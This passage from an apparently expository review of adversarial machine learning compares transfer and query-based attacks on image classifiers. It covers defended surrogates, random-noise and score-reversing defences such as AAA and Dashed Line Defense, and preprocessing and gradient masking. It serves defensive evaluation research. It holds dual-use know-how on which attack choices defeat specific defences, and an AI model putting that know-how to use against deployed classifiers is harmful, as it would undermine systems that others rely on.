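In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this with 18 surrogate networks and 163 targets. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended networks on CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended networks on ImageNet. All the defended networks came from RobustBench, and the untargeted attacks stayed within its budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. To choose defended surrogates, Fenaux and colleagues ranked the RobustBench models for each dataset by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and took the worst, the median and the best.

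Of the nine attacks, four appeared earlier (Admix, VNI-FGSM, OPS and AutoAttack). AutoAttack runs on the surrogate here. PGN searches for flat regions of the loss. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting collection of networks. BIA and CDTP train a separate network to generate perturbations. SSAH changes only fine detail.

The defended targets mislabel 12.28% of the CIFAR-10 images and 28.34% of the ImageNet images without any attack. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to these error rates, averaged over the nine attacks.

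| Targets | Undefended surrogates | Worst defended | Median defended | Best defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

Undefended surrogates do better than defended ones against undefended targets, by at least 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 points on ImageNet. Against defended targets, every defended surrogate does better on average than the undefended ones, and the median defended surrogate more than doubles the added errors on both datasets.

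The strongest attacks gain more from defended surrogates than the average attack does. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM adds 3.40 points of error with undefended surrogates and 17.19 with the median defended one. OPS adds the most with undefended surrogates, 4.61 points. Dividing 17.19 by 4.61 gives the paper's headline figure, that tests with undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by up to 3.73 times. If clean errors are included, the ratio falls to 1.74 (29.47% against 16.89%). Excluding them is right because no attack caused them, but ratios of such small numbers are sensitive to small changes, so the difference of 12.58 points is easier to interpret. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues report a difference of 4.22 points and a ratio of 2.15.

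### The order of the nine attacks

The next table ranks the attacks by how many errors they caused, with 1 for the most. Each cell gives the rank on CIFAR-10, then the rank on ImageNet. The surrogates and targets in the "Standard test" column are undefended, and the targets in all the other columns are defended.

| Attack | Standard test | Undefended surrogates | Worst defended | Median defended | Best defended |
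|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 6 / 6 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| PGN | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| Admix | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| OPS | 5 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| AutoAttack | 2 / 7 | 6 / 8 | 6 / 6 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| LGV | 1 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| CDTP | 7 / 4 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 7 |
| BIA | 8 / 8 | 8 / 7 | 9 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 8 / 8 |
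| SSAH | 9 / 9 | 9 / 6 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 8 | 9 / 9 |

Using defended surrogates changes the ranking of attacks, mostly among those worth using. Against defended targets, OPS leads on both datasets with undefended surrogates but never ranks higher than third with a defended one. VNI-FGSM rises to first on both datasets with the median defended surrogate. Replacing the undefended surrogates with the median defended one reverses the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of attacks on CIFAR-10 (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.56) and 13 on ImageNet ($\tau$ = 0.28).

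Part of this is a floor effect. With undefended surrogates on defended ImageNet targets, the attacks in second to ninth place are within 1.5 points of each other, so chance differences could reorder them. The rankings on the two datasets also agree less with undefended surrogates ($\tau = 0.61$) than with any of the defended ones (0.83 to 0.89), as we would expect if the undefended order were partly noise. But the swap between OPS and VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 is too large to attribute to chance, because OPS is 1.2 points ahead with undefended surrogates and 7.1 points behind with the median defended one.

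For the undefended runs, Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates named in each attack's original paper, or a default set if the paper named none. The ranking of undefended runs therefore compares combinations of attack and surrogate. The defended columns are a better comparison of the attacks themselves, because every attack there uses the same surrogate network.

### Why the gain is larger in RobustBlack

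*RobustBlack* replaces the undefended surrogate with a defended one more cleanly, because both surrogates in its single-surrogate attacks are WideResNet-101-2, a wide variant of ResNet. The hybrid attacks BASES and TREMBA use several networks at once, and their defended surrogates also include a Swin-B. TREMBA trains a generator of perturbations on the surrogates and then searches over the generator's inputs. The budget is 4/255, and the images are the 5,000 from ImageNet that RobustBench uses, as in the experiments of Fenaux and colleagues.

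Replacing undefended surrogates with defended ones lowered success rates by 35.19 points on average against an undefended ResNet-50, but raised them by 6.42 points against four defended targets. Against one of these, Swin-L, which is among the strongest models on the leaderboard, the success rate of GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. White-box AutoAttack succeeds on about 26% of images against Swin-L, so BASES rose from a twentieth of the white-box rate to almost half. The undefended surrogates therefore explain much of the attack's low success rate, but not all of it.

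The BASES result needs some caution because the same team trained the Swin-B surrogate and the Swin-L target with the same defence. The two are different sizes of one model, and an attacker will rarely have a surrogate so similar to the target. GHOST's surrogate came from another team and has a different architecture, so the smaller gain in GHOST is better evidence for an effect of robustness in general.

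LGV and UAP gained less than the other attacks. UAP applies one perturbation to every picture and is weak even with an ordinary surrogate and an undefended target, where its success rate was 7.11%. LGV's extra training seems to destroy the surrogate's robustness. In *RobustBlack*, ten networks that LGV derived from the defended surrogate all had 0% robust accuracy, whereas ten GHOST variants of the same surrogate averaged 51.54%. An attacker who gives LGV a defended surrogate therefore ends up computing the attack on undefended networks. Consistent with this, LGV with the best defended surrogate made undefended CIFAR-10 targets mislabel 95.48% of the pictures, while the next best attack reached 32.78%.

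The average gain of 6.42 points seems to disagree with the ImageNet results of Fenaux and colleagues, whose defended surrogates gained only 1.71 to 2.68 points over undefended ones. Some of the gap comes from how success is measured. *RobustBlack* counts a success whenever the attack changes the target's answer. Fenaux and colleagues measure lost accuracy over all pictures, so pictures that the target already mislabels cannot add to the loss. Their defended targets average 71.66% accuracy, so dividing these gains by 0.7166 gives a gain of 2.4 to 3.7 points among correctly labelled pictures.

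The choice of attacks accounts for most of the remaining difference. On ImageNet, BIA, CDTP and SSAH gain a point or less from any defended surrogate, and some of them lose. These three lower the average of the nine attacks. *RobustBlack* uses none of them, though it includes BASES and TREMBA, which can query the target. For Admix, VNI-FGSM, OPS and PGN alone, the median defended surrogate gains 5.2 points over all pictures, or about 7.2 among correctly labelled ones. The two studies agree fairly well on strong attacks, though their surrogates and targets differ and the match may be partly luck.

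### Larger budgets

At RobustBench's budgets, a defended surrogate is a poor choice against an undefended target. Two studies with a budget of 16/255 found the opposite.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. They tested transfer on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, using four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. Their attack, MIG, is a momentum method that uses gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the picture and weighted by pixel brightness, instead of the gradient at the picture itself. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

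| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3 | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 78.3 | 26.6 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 64.3 | 48.1 | 16.2 |
| Defended | Defended | 64.3 | 13.2 | 51.2 |

Defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of both defended and ordinary targets by about 51 points, which was a larger share of the defended targets' accuracy. Awad and colleagues conclude from the 13.2% in the last row that defended networks are especially vulnerable to one another, but those targets were already 14 points less accurate before the attack. The clearer effect is that defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 35 points more than ordinary surrogates did.

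That gain is so large partly because the defences were weak. Awad and colleagues trained the defended models against perturbations of up to 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255. Their defended DenseNet-201 is less than 10% accurate under white-box PGD at 5/255, so there can be little robustness left at 16/255. The result is therefore weak evidence about RobustBench models at 4/255.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 500 pictures that every network in the comparison labels correctly. At 16/255, plain PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled other undefended networks on 6.2% of the pictures on average. With a defended Swin-B as the surrogate, the same attack averaged 78.5% on undefended targets. OPS on the undefended ResNet-50 averaged 71.9%. However, the Swin-B differs from the ResNet-50 in architecture as well as training,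 and architecture also matters, since OPS on an undefended ConvNeXt-B reached 95.5%.

The budget is the most likely reason the studies disagree about undefended targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation of 16/255 can damage a picture enough to confuse many networks, whether or not they share a weakness. Running the same surrogates and targets at both budgets would test this.

The budget also affects how attacks rank when surrogate and target are both defended. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used four adversarially trained networks as surrogates for one another. Average success rates were 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS at 4/255, but 37.2% and 48.5% at 16/255. They take the tie at 4/255 as a sign that shared weaknesses matter more than clever attack design. Yet OPS rarely fooled its own surrogates at that budget. It succeeded on 8.4% of the pictures on the defended Swin-B, against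 PGD's 32.4%, and still fooled the defended ViT-B about as often as PGD did (13.8% and 13.6%). OPS seems to find fewer adversarial pictures than PGD, but ones that transfer better. Attack design also matters in the results of Fenaux and colleagues, where the best defended ImageNet surrogate adds 8.15 points of error with Admix and 4.88 with AutoAttack.

### How close the match must be

Sharing a defence can matter more than sharing an architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 to attack a defended ResNet-50 through different surrogates. An undefended ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded on only 2 of 500 pictures, while defended surrogates of three other architectures succeeded on 34 to 37. White-box PGD fooled the same target on 161, so the defended surrogates succeeded less than a quarter as often.

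It is less clear whether the surrogate's degree of robustness matters. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each pick to attack all the other models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor once the surrogate has some defence. With only ten surrogates, though, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 0.8.

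To match the defence, the attacker has to know or guess whether there is one. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker chooses a type of surrogate and the defender a type of target. Knowing the defender's choice gained the attacker between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and nothing in the other seven. The gains are small because the defended surrogate is usually the right guess anyway. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the defender's best strategy under this calculation is to use an undefended target about 22% of the time. This result depends on counting errors on clean images, because undefended networks make fewer of them. With those errors subtracted, the defended target is the better choice against either surrogate.

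Matching also matters for purifiers, defences that clean the picture before classification. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked DiffPure at 4/255 through two surrogate purifiers. The attack succeeded on 7.4% of the pictures when the surrogate was a simple mean filter, and on 63.6% when it was a short diffusion process, which is closer to what DiffPure does. But the attacker had an exact copy of the classifier behind the purifier, so the experiment shows only that perturbations transfer between purifiers. A fully black-box attack would probably do worse.

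### Do defended networks share features?

The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on similar features of the picture, so they also share weaknesses. The earlier linear approximation for small perturbations shows what this would mean for an attack. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss. A single step $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$ changes the target's loss by about

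$$\delta^\top g_t = \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}.$$

If the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel value, this equals $\epsilon\|g_t\|_1$, the white-box maximum. If the signs are unrelated, the terms largely cancel.

*RobustBlack* compared gradients on 1,000 pictures and found that, as expected, those of defended targets align more closely with those of defended surrogates than with those of undefended ones, even across very different architectures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues marked each pixel value as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive, depending on whether its gradient passed a small threshold, and compared these maps on 100 pictures. Similarity was clearly positive for pairs of defended networks and almost zero for pairs with at least one undefended network. PGD also transferred less well between the latter pairs.

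This only partly supports the explanation. As the formula shows, aligned gradients are nearly the same thing as transfer, so they do not explain why the networks became aligned. Transfer also does not require aligned gradients, since OPS transferred between undefended networks on most pictures at 16/255 even though their gradients had almost no alignment with one another.

Evidence about the features themselves is weaker. Awad and colleagues computed which pixels influenced the prediction. For a picture of an ostrich, a defended DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. A few such pictures illustrate the difference but are not enough to establish that it holds generally.

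LGV comes closer to an experiment because its extra training removes a defended surrogate's robustness. Most of the surrogate's advantage against defended targets disappears too. On CIFAR-10, replacing the undefended surrogates with the best defended one gained LGV 0.7 points and VNI-FGSM 12.2. This suggests that the advantage comes from the robustness itself or from something lost along with it. But LGV also attacks a collection of networks and differs from VNI-FGSM in other ways. A better test would retrain one defended surrogate in stages and run the same simple attack at each stage.

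### What a fair comparison must fix and vary

Anyone comparing transfer attacks on a defended target should give every attack the same surrogate. Otherwise the ranking may reflect differences between the surrogates, as it may in the undefended runs of Fenaux and colleagues. Each attack should then be run with both an undefended and a defended surrogate of the same architecture, because undefended surrogates can rank OPS above VNI-FGSM when an attacker with a defended surrogate would find the reverse. One defended surrogate is too few, since Admix, PGN and VNI-FGSM each ranked first at least once across the three defended surrogates on each dataset.

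The defended surrogates should come from a different team and training recipe than the target, unless the aim is to measure how much a closely related surrogate helps the attack. If an attack alters the surrogate, as LGV does, evaluators should check the surrogate's robustness after the alteration.

Results at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 16/255 should be ranked separately, because using a defended surrogate may hurt attacks on undefended targets at one budget and help them at the other. Success rates should count only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack, and should be reported alongside the white-box success rate at the same budget.

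## Defences that disturb the attacker's queries

Adversarial training reduces the number of errors within the attacker's budget. Other defences leave most of those errors in place and make them harder to find. The target may add random noise to each picture, alter the scores it returns, or resize or compress the picture before classifying it. Most of these defences don't require retraining the classifier, so they take little compute to add. But a query attack against them can fail on a picture that has an adversarial example well inside the budget, so a low success rate does not show that the network is robust.

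### How noise spoils a gradient estimate

Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient of the margin $\Delta$ by finite differences. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, moves the picture a small probing step $h$ along it, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{\Delta(x+hu)-\Delta(x)}{h}\,u .$$

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study a defence, RND, that adds fresh Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every query. The two answers then contain different noise, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the margin is roughly linear near the picture, the fraction becomes

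$$\frac{\Delta(x+hu+\sigma v_1)-\Delta(x+\sigma v_2)}{h} \approx \nabla\Delta\cdot u \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{h}\,\nabla\Delta\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants, and the second is noise. When the entries of $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are standard normal, the slope has a typical size of $\|\nabla\Delta\|$ and the noise a typical size of $\sqrt2\,(\sigma/h)\,\|\nabla\Delta\|$. The noise is therefore typically $\sqrt2\,\sigma/h$ times as large as the slope for any network.

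If the noise has $\sigma = 0.02$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and the margin's gradient has length 10, the difference between two noisy margins has a standard deviation of 0.28. Along a direction where the margin falls with slope −10, a probing step of 0.001 lowers the true margin by 0.01. The estimated slope is then −10 ± 283, and its sign is wrong 49% of the time. A step of 0.05 lowers the margin by 0.5, so the estimate is −10 ± 5.7 and the sign is wrong only 4% of the time.

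Large steps can also make an attack fail, because the margin is not really linear. When Qin and colleagues raised the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES, which averages estimates over many random directions, rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. Still, a moderate increase can defeat weak noise. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when the step and the noise were both 0.01. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that small noise neutralises most query attacks. Qin and colleagues consider this an overestimate because attackers can enlarge their steps.

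Qin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of queries the attacker needs, and the bound grows with $\sigma/h$. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is the wrong kind of bound. A defender needs a lower bound, because an upper bound doesn't guarantee that an attack will take many queries.

### Noise in a random search

Square Attack and other random searches only compare two margins, so noise matters only when it reverses the comparison. If the true change in the margin is $\delta$, the linear approximation gives

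$$P(\text{wrong choice}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\delta|}{\sqrt2\,\sigma\,\|\nabla\Delta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rates of 49% and 4% from the example apply here too. The advantage of Square Attack is that its large early squares can move the margin far more than the noise does. Its later, smaller squares are easier to misjudge.

Rejecting a good change wastes a query, while keeping a bad one undoes some of the attack's progress. If the attacker stores the lowest margin seen so far instead of querying the current picture again, one reading that was low by chance becomes the value that every later change has to beat.

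Qin and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong choice by $2L\sigma\sqrt d/|\delta|$, where $L$ limits how fast the margin can change and $d$ is the number of pixel values. For an Inception-v3 input, $\sqrt d$ is about 518. With $L = 10$ and the larger step of the example, the bound is 414, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula correctly shows that more noise and smaller changes cause more mistakes, but not how many.

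### What averaging costs

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same picture several times and averaging the scores. Averaging $M$ answers divides the noise by $\sqrt M$. To make the step of 0.001 as reliable as the step of 0.05, the attacker must reduce the noise fiftyfold, which takes 2,500 answers for each of the two pictures. Estimating a single slope then takes 5,000 queries, half of the usual 10,000.

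In the measurements, averaging was a poor substitute for a larger step. On ImageNet with noise of 0.02 and a step of 0.001, NES failed on 76.2% of the pictures. Averaging ten answers, with ten times as many queries allowed, reduced this only to 69.1%. When the limit stayed at 10,000 queries, averaging raised the failure rate to 78.1%, because NES could take fewer steps. But under the same limit, averaging reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. The seven attacks in this comparison ranked in the same order with and without averaging.

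In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues chose the best step and number of repeats for each attack. With those settings, NES failed on only 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures at the same noise level. The two tests may have used different networks, but a gap this large suggests that the tiny step caused most of the earlier failures.

### Whether noise changes the order

That tuned comparison gives the best evidence on ranking. It used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50, at most 10,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. ZO-signSGD and NES estimate gradients from random directions. Bandit does too, but also reuses information from earlier estimates. SignHunter and ECO search directly over perturbations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

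| Attack | Undefended | Random noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100.0 | 89.9 | 84.1 |
| NES | 100.0 | 75.5 | 27.6 |
| SignHunter | 97.0 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| ZO-signSGD | 76.5 | 67.0 | 18.5 |
| Bandit | 98.0 | 46.4 | 58.4 |
| ECO | 100.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |

Adding noise changed the order of the attacks. ZO-signSGD was 21.5 points behind Bandit without a defence but 20.6 points ahead with noise, far more than chance could explain. Square Attack ranked first throughout, but the order of the attacks below it depended heavily on the type of defence. The rankings under noise and adversarial training agree on only eight of the 15 pairs of attacks (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.07). An average over "defended targets" would hide this difference. The two defences also work together, since adding noise to the adversarially trained network reduced Square Attack's success rate from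 84.1% to 61.4%.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested random self-ensemble (RSE), a defence that adds noise to the input and to the features at every layer, then averages several predictions. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries, and reported the accuracy left under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. NES and SPSA, which are similar gradient estimators, and NATTACK, which learns a distribution of likely adversarial pictures, all reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%. The RSE network, which is 86.1% accurate on clean pictures, kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, 78.7% under SPSA and 48.6% under NATTACK.

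The three attacks tied on the undefended network, so it is impossible to say whether RSE changed their order. On an adversarially trained network, NES, SPSA and NATTACK left accuracy at 65.5%, 61.1% and 48.6%. This is the same order as on RSE, but NATTACK's lead over SPSA was 12.5 points, compared with 30.1 on RSE. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures of NES and SPSA to random predictions that make the estimated gradients useless.

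Settings may matter a great deal here too. NES fooled RSE on 7% of the correctly labelled pictures in this test, but on 60.4% in the tuned experiments of Qin and colleagues. They also used a different network and a larger perturbation budget (0.05 instead of 0.031), so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from tuning.

In one study, *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024), the defence did not change the ranking of attacks by strength. It splits each picture into patches and sends every patch through a randomly chosen network that tries to remove perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the network's accuracy after 2,500 queries from 0.9% to 67.8% under Square Attack, from 3.0% to 74.4% under SimBA (another random search), from 11.9% to 81.8% under NES, from 60.0% to 82.9% under the Boundary Attack, and from 72.6% to 84.8% under HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that estimates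 the direction of the boundary. The ranking on ImageNet was also the same with and without the defence.

Two unrelated rankings of five attacks have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But it is less informative than it looks, because the two label-only attacks were weak within 2,500 queries even without a defence. The defended CIFAR-10 system is only 84.1% accurate on clean pictures, so HopSkipJump had no measurable effect on it. The attacks also had fixed settings, and Guo and colleagues did not adapt any attack to the random purifiers.

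The comparison with DISCO, a purifier used here without randomness, shows that the protection comes from randomness. Square Attack left DISCO with 2.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.1% on ImageNet, about the same as the undefended networks (0.9% and 5.2%). A fixed purifier therefore makes the attacker's search only slightly harder.

### Altered scores

Noise changes some predictions and so costs a little accuracy. A defence can avoid this by altering the scores after the network has chosen its label. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced such a defence, AAA, which exploits the habit of score-based attacks of keeping any change that lowers the margin. Its linear version divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reflects each interval about its midpoint $m$:

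$$\Delta_{\text{shown}} = 2m - \Delta, \qquad m = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{\Delta}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \tfrac12\right)\tau .$$

With the default $\tau = 6$, the defence reflects margins between 0 and 6 about the midpoint, 3, so a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise and rejects the change. A change in the wrong direction, from 5 to 5.5, appears as a drop from 1 to 0.5, and the attacker keeps it. The attacker can make progress only with a single change large enough to leave the interval. The defence adjusts the scores to produce the shown margin and a well-calibrated confidence, without changing the predicted label.

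On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28 with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy against the standard Square Attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence in the test, kept 67.44%.

The reversal is systematic, so an attacker can reverse it again by looking for higher margins. Chen and colleagues offered a second version, AAA-sine, whose shown margin rises in some stretches and falls in others. In 2026, Fu and colleagues tested both versions using Square Attack's random squares with four rules for accepting a change. The standard rule keeps changes that lower the shown margin. The reversing rule switches between seeking lower and higher margins whenever progress stalls. The exploring rule accepts a worse result with a fixed probability, and the annealing rule with a probability that shrinks over time.

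Fu and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, one per class, with 2,500 queries and a budget of 0.05. The table shows the accuracy left, in per cent, for RegNet-Y, a convolutional network. The last column shows their own defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD).

| Acceptance rule | Undefended | Random noise (0.02) | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 53.8 | 79.9 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
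| Reversing | 6.9 | 58.2 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 77.7 |
| Exploring | 32.4 | 56.3 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Annealing | 61.5 | 58.4 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

The standard rule is the best of the four without a defence and the worst against AAA-linear, and the same holds on the two other networks in the experiment. The ranking of the defences also changes with the rule. AAA-linear looks strongest under the standard rule but is the weakest when each defence is tested against the rule that damages it most. All four rules are versions of one attack, so the experiment does not show whether Square Attack would keep its lead over NES or SignHunter on a target defended this way.

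DLD divides each interval into narrow bands and shows the margin in the correct order in some bands and in reverse order in others, so an attacker cannot rely on either lower or higher readings. Fu and colleagues prove that the standard rule succeeds against a randomised version with probability at most $p^{\lfloor(\tau-\eta)/\eta\rfloor}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correctly ordered reading and $\eta$ is the largest change in margin per step. This bound is about 3% for $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 6$ and $\eta = 1$, but the standard rule succeeded on 23.6% of the pictures in the experiment. The proof assumes an initial margin of at least $\tau$ and small steps, and some pictures or some of Square Attack's large early squares probably violate these assumptions.

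The 66.3% in DLD's column is the worst result among four rules that DLD's designers chose, none of which was designed around DLD's bands. AAA-sine was also meant to withstand adaptive attackers. AAA and DLD leave every label unchanged, so they offer no protection against label-only or transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues reply that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based ones need dozens.

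### Preprocessing the attacker does not know about

Most deployed classifiers crop, resize or compress a picture before classifying it, usually for convenience and not as a defence. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measures how much this hinders label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18. The table below gives the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, so smaller is better for the attacker. In each cell, the first figure is for an attacker unaware of the preprocessing and the second is for one who accounts for it. Sign-OPT is a label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest.

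| Preprocessing | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 / 3.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 6.5 / 5.8 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 / 3.7 | 21.2 / 4.7 | 24.8 / 5.8 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 / 6.0 | 32.7 / 7.4 | 38.2 / 9.1 |

Bilinear resizing that the attacker doesn't know about makes the perturbation about seven times as large. The sevenfold loss of effectiveness that the paper reports is this increase in distance, not a fall in the success rate, which depends on the budget.

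Nearest-pixel resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21, so an attacker who spreads a perturbation evenly over the large picture wastes most of it. The perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is $1024/224 \approx 4.6$ times as large as necessary, which explains HopSkipJump's measured increase from 3.6 to 16.5. More queries do not fix this. In a related test with the targeted attack QEBA, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries and stayed above that of an attack that accounted for the preprocessing.

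The three attacks rank in the same order in every row, whether or not the attacker knows about the preprocessing. The four targeted attacks also keep their order under cropping and resizing. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that knowing the preprocessor matters more than choosing the best attack. This is clearly right for resizing, where informed Sign-OPT needs 9.1 and uninformed HopSkipJump needs 25.5, but not for cropping, where uninformed HopSkipJump (4.2) still beats informed Sign-OPT (5.8).

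Compression even weakened the classifier against an attacker who knew about it. JPEG compression at quality 60 raised HopSkipJump's distance from 3.6 to 9.2 when the attack ignored the compression, but lowered it to 1.5 when the attack accounted for the compression. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* likewise reports that a label-only attack that accounts for the resizing step overcomes most defences designed for that step.

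### Gradient masking

A defence can also mislead white-box tests through gradient masking. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. But slightly larger changes still alter the rounded image, and the network that receives it is as fragile as before.

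Black-box attacks can expose gradient masking caused by rounding, since a query attack can test changes larger than the rounding step and a transfer attack takes its gradients from a surrogate. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks (2017)*, which introduced the Boundary Attack, argues that label-only attacks cope better with simple defences than attacks that need gradients or scores. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box result overstates the defence's robustness, because an attacker with full access could also run the black-box attack.

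One defence that Dong and colleagues tested, ADP, fits this description. It trains several networks to give diverse predictions. White-box I-FGSM left it with 12.2% accuracy, while NATTACK left it with only 2.4%. Masked gradients could explain the gap, although I-FGSM may just have been the weaker attack. On an adversarially trained network, where masking is less of a concern, the two attacks left nearly the same accuracy, 48.3% and 48.6%.

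The failure of a query attack does not show that a defence is robust, because some defences disturb queries as well as gradients. RSE kept at least 48.6% accuracy against the three query attacks, but only 23.5% against white-box I-FGSM with gradients averaged over the noise. Query attacks alone would therefore have overstated RSE's accuracy under attack by a factor of at least two. Defences that alter scores also need to be tested with transfer or label-only attacks, which do not use the scores.

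### Should attacks adapt before anyone ranks them?

An attack may rank well against a fixed defence only because it happens to suit that defence. NES ranks second of six against noise in the tuned comparison, but it does badly with a tiny probing step, and someone who tested only that setting might conclude that gradient estimation can't work against noise. Similarly, a benchmark that ran every attack in its standard form against AAA-linear would mainly measure which attacks happen to make changes large enough to leave an interval.

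The usual reply is that each attack should first be adapted to the defence, as evaluators of white-box attacks already expect. Adapted attacks also give a less optimistic estimate of how well the defences work. *Beware the Black-Box (2020)* ran six attacks against nine defences on two datasets, and on each dataset seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25% against an adaptive black-box attacker. This result measures how much protection remained and does not rank the attacks.

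There is always another way to adapt an attack to a defence. If researchers work for a month on adapting their own attack and an afternoon on its rivals, the ranking reflects that difference in effort. A real attacker also does not know which defence the target uses, and Chen and colleagues argue that finding out takes many queries.

Judging by the available figures, the added burden on the attacker often appears modest. Sitawarin and colleagues identified the resizing step of public models with about 49 queries on average when it was a common type, and 632 when it could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels. The attacker does this once per target, not once per picture. The reversing rule needs no identification, but it weakens the attack on an undefended target by an amount that varies by network. It left RegNet-Y with 6.9% accuracy instead of 3.1%, and the vision transformer MaxViT-T with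 39.1% instead of 15.1%.

A fair ranking would therefore require giving every attack the same choice of adaptations, choosing the settings on separate images, and counting the queries used to identify the defence. None of these studies does all three. Qin and colleagues come closest because they tuned the step size and number of repeats for each attack, so the reversal between ZO-signSGD and Bandit is unlikely to be an accident of settings. The unchanged order in the PuriDefense experiments is weaker evidence because an attack adapted to random purifiers could still move up the ranking.

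## Targets trained on different data

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker's surrogates and the target were trained on the same dataset. A real attacker often doesn't know what data the target was trained on. Papers use "out-of-distribution" for three situations, and each can affect different attacks.

The surrogate and the target may be trained on different data. For example, an attacker who has only ImageNet networks might attack a classifier of bird species. This mismatch can weaken transfer and hybrid attacks, which depend on a surrogate. Square Attack uses no surrogate, so the mismatch cannot affect it.

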